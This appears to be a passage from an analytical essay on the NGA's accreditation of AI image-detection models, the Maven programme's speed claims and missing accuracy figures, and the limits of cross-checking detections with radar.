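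In March 2025, Whitworth still wanted a standard government framework for judging the risks of AI models (Albon, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*, 2025). Two months later, he announced the first two accredited models, one of which NGA used in Maven, its programme for detecting objects in images and video. In 2026, the agency invited companies to submit computer-vision models for a 90-day accreditation process (SpaceNews, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). Whitworth's successor has promised an AI plan that will include "maturing AI governance" (Breaking Defense, *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026).

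Good test procedures should keep out bad models, and a shared standard makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering test. But accreditation covers a model and how its developers tested it, while an operator has to judge a detection from a particular place and sensor. An accredited ship detector could perform better in one harbour than another, as MARS-S2L does from country to country, so NGA would still need to sample its output in each region. Neither the launch announcement nor Whitworth's speech gives the pass mark or explains what happens when conditions change.

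Most public information about Maven concerns its speed. In his May 2025 speech, Whitworth reported that Maven had 20,000 active users and that the delay in running its models had fallen by 80% in a year. He said a team of 20 using Maven and a related system had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. He also said Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

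The speech contains no accuracy figures. On its undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The page gives no numbers or test conditions, so readers can't tell whether this applies to tanks in open desert or lorries in a crowded town. NGA may have good reasons to keep such details from adversaries, but it could still give error rates to the commanders who receive its products.

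The nearest equivalent to the methane test may be a check against a second sensor. If a detector finds a ship in an optical image, software could look for a metal object of the same size in a radar image taken at about the same time. Whitworth said that NGA was running at least three tests of multimodal models, which combine several kinds of data, and expected them to improve positive identification. Such models may well be more accurate, but if one model uses both images to make the detection, the radar image can no longer serve as an independent check.
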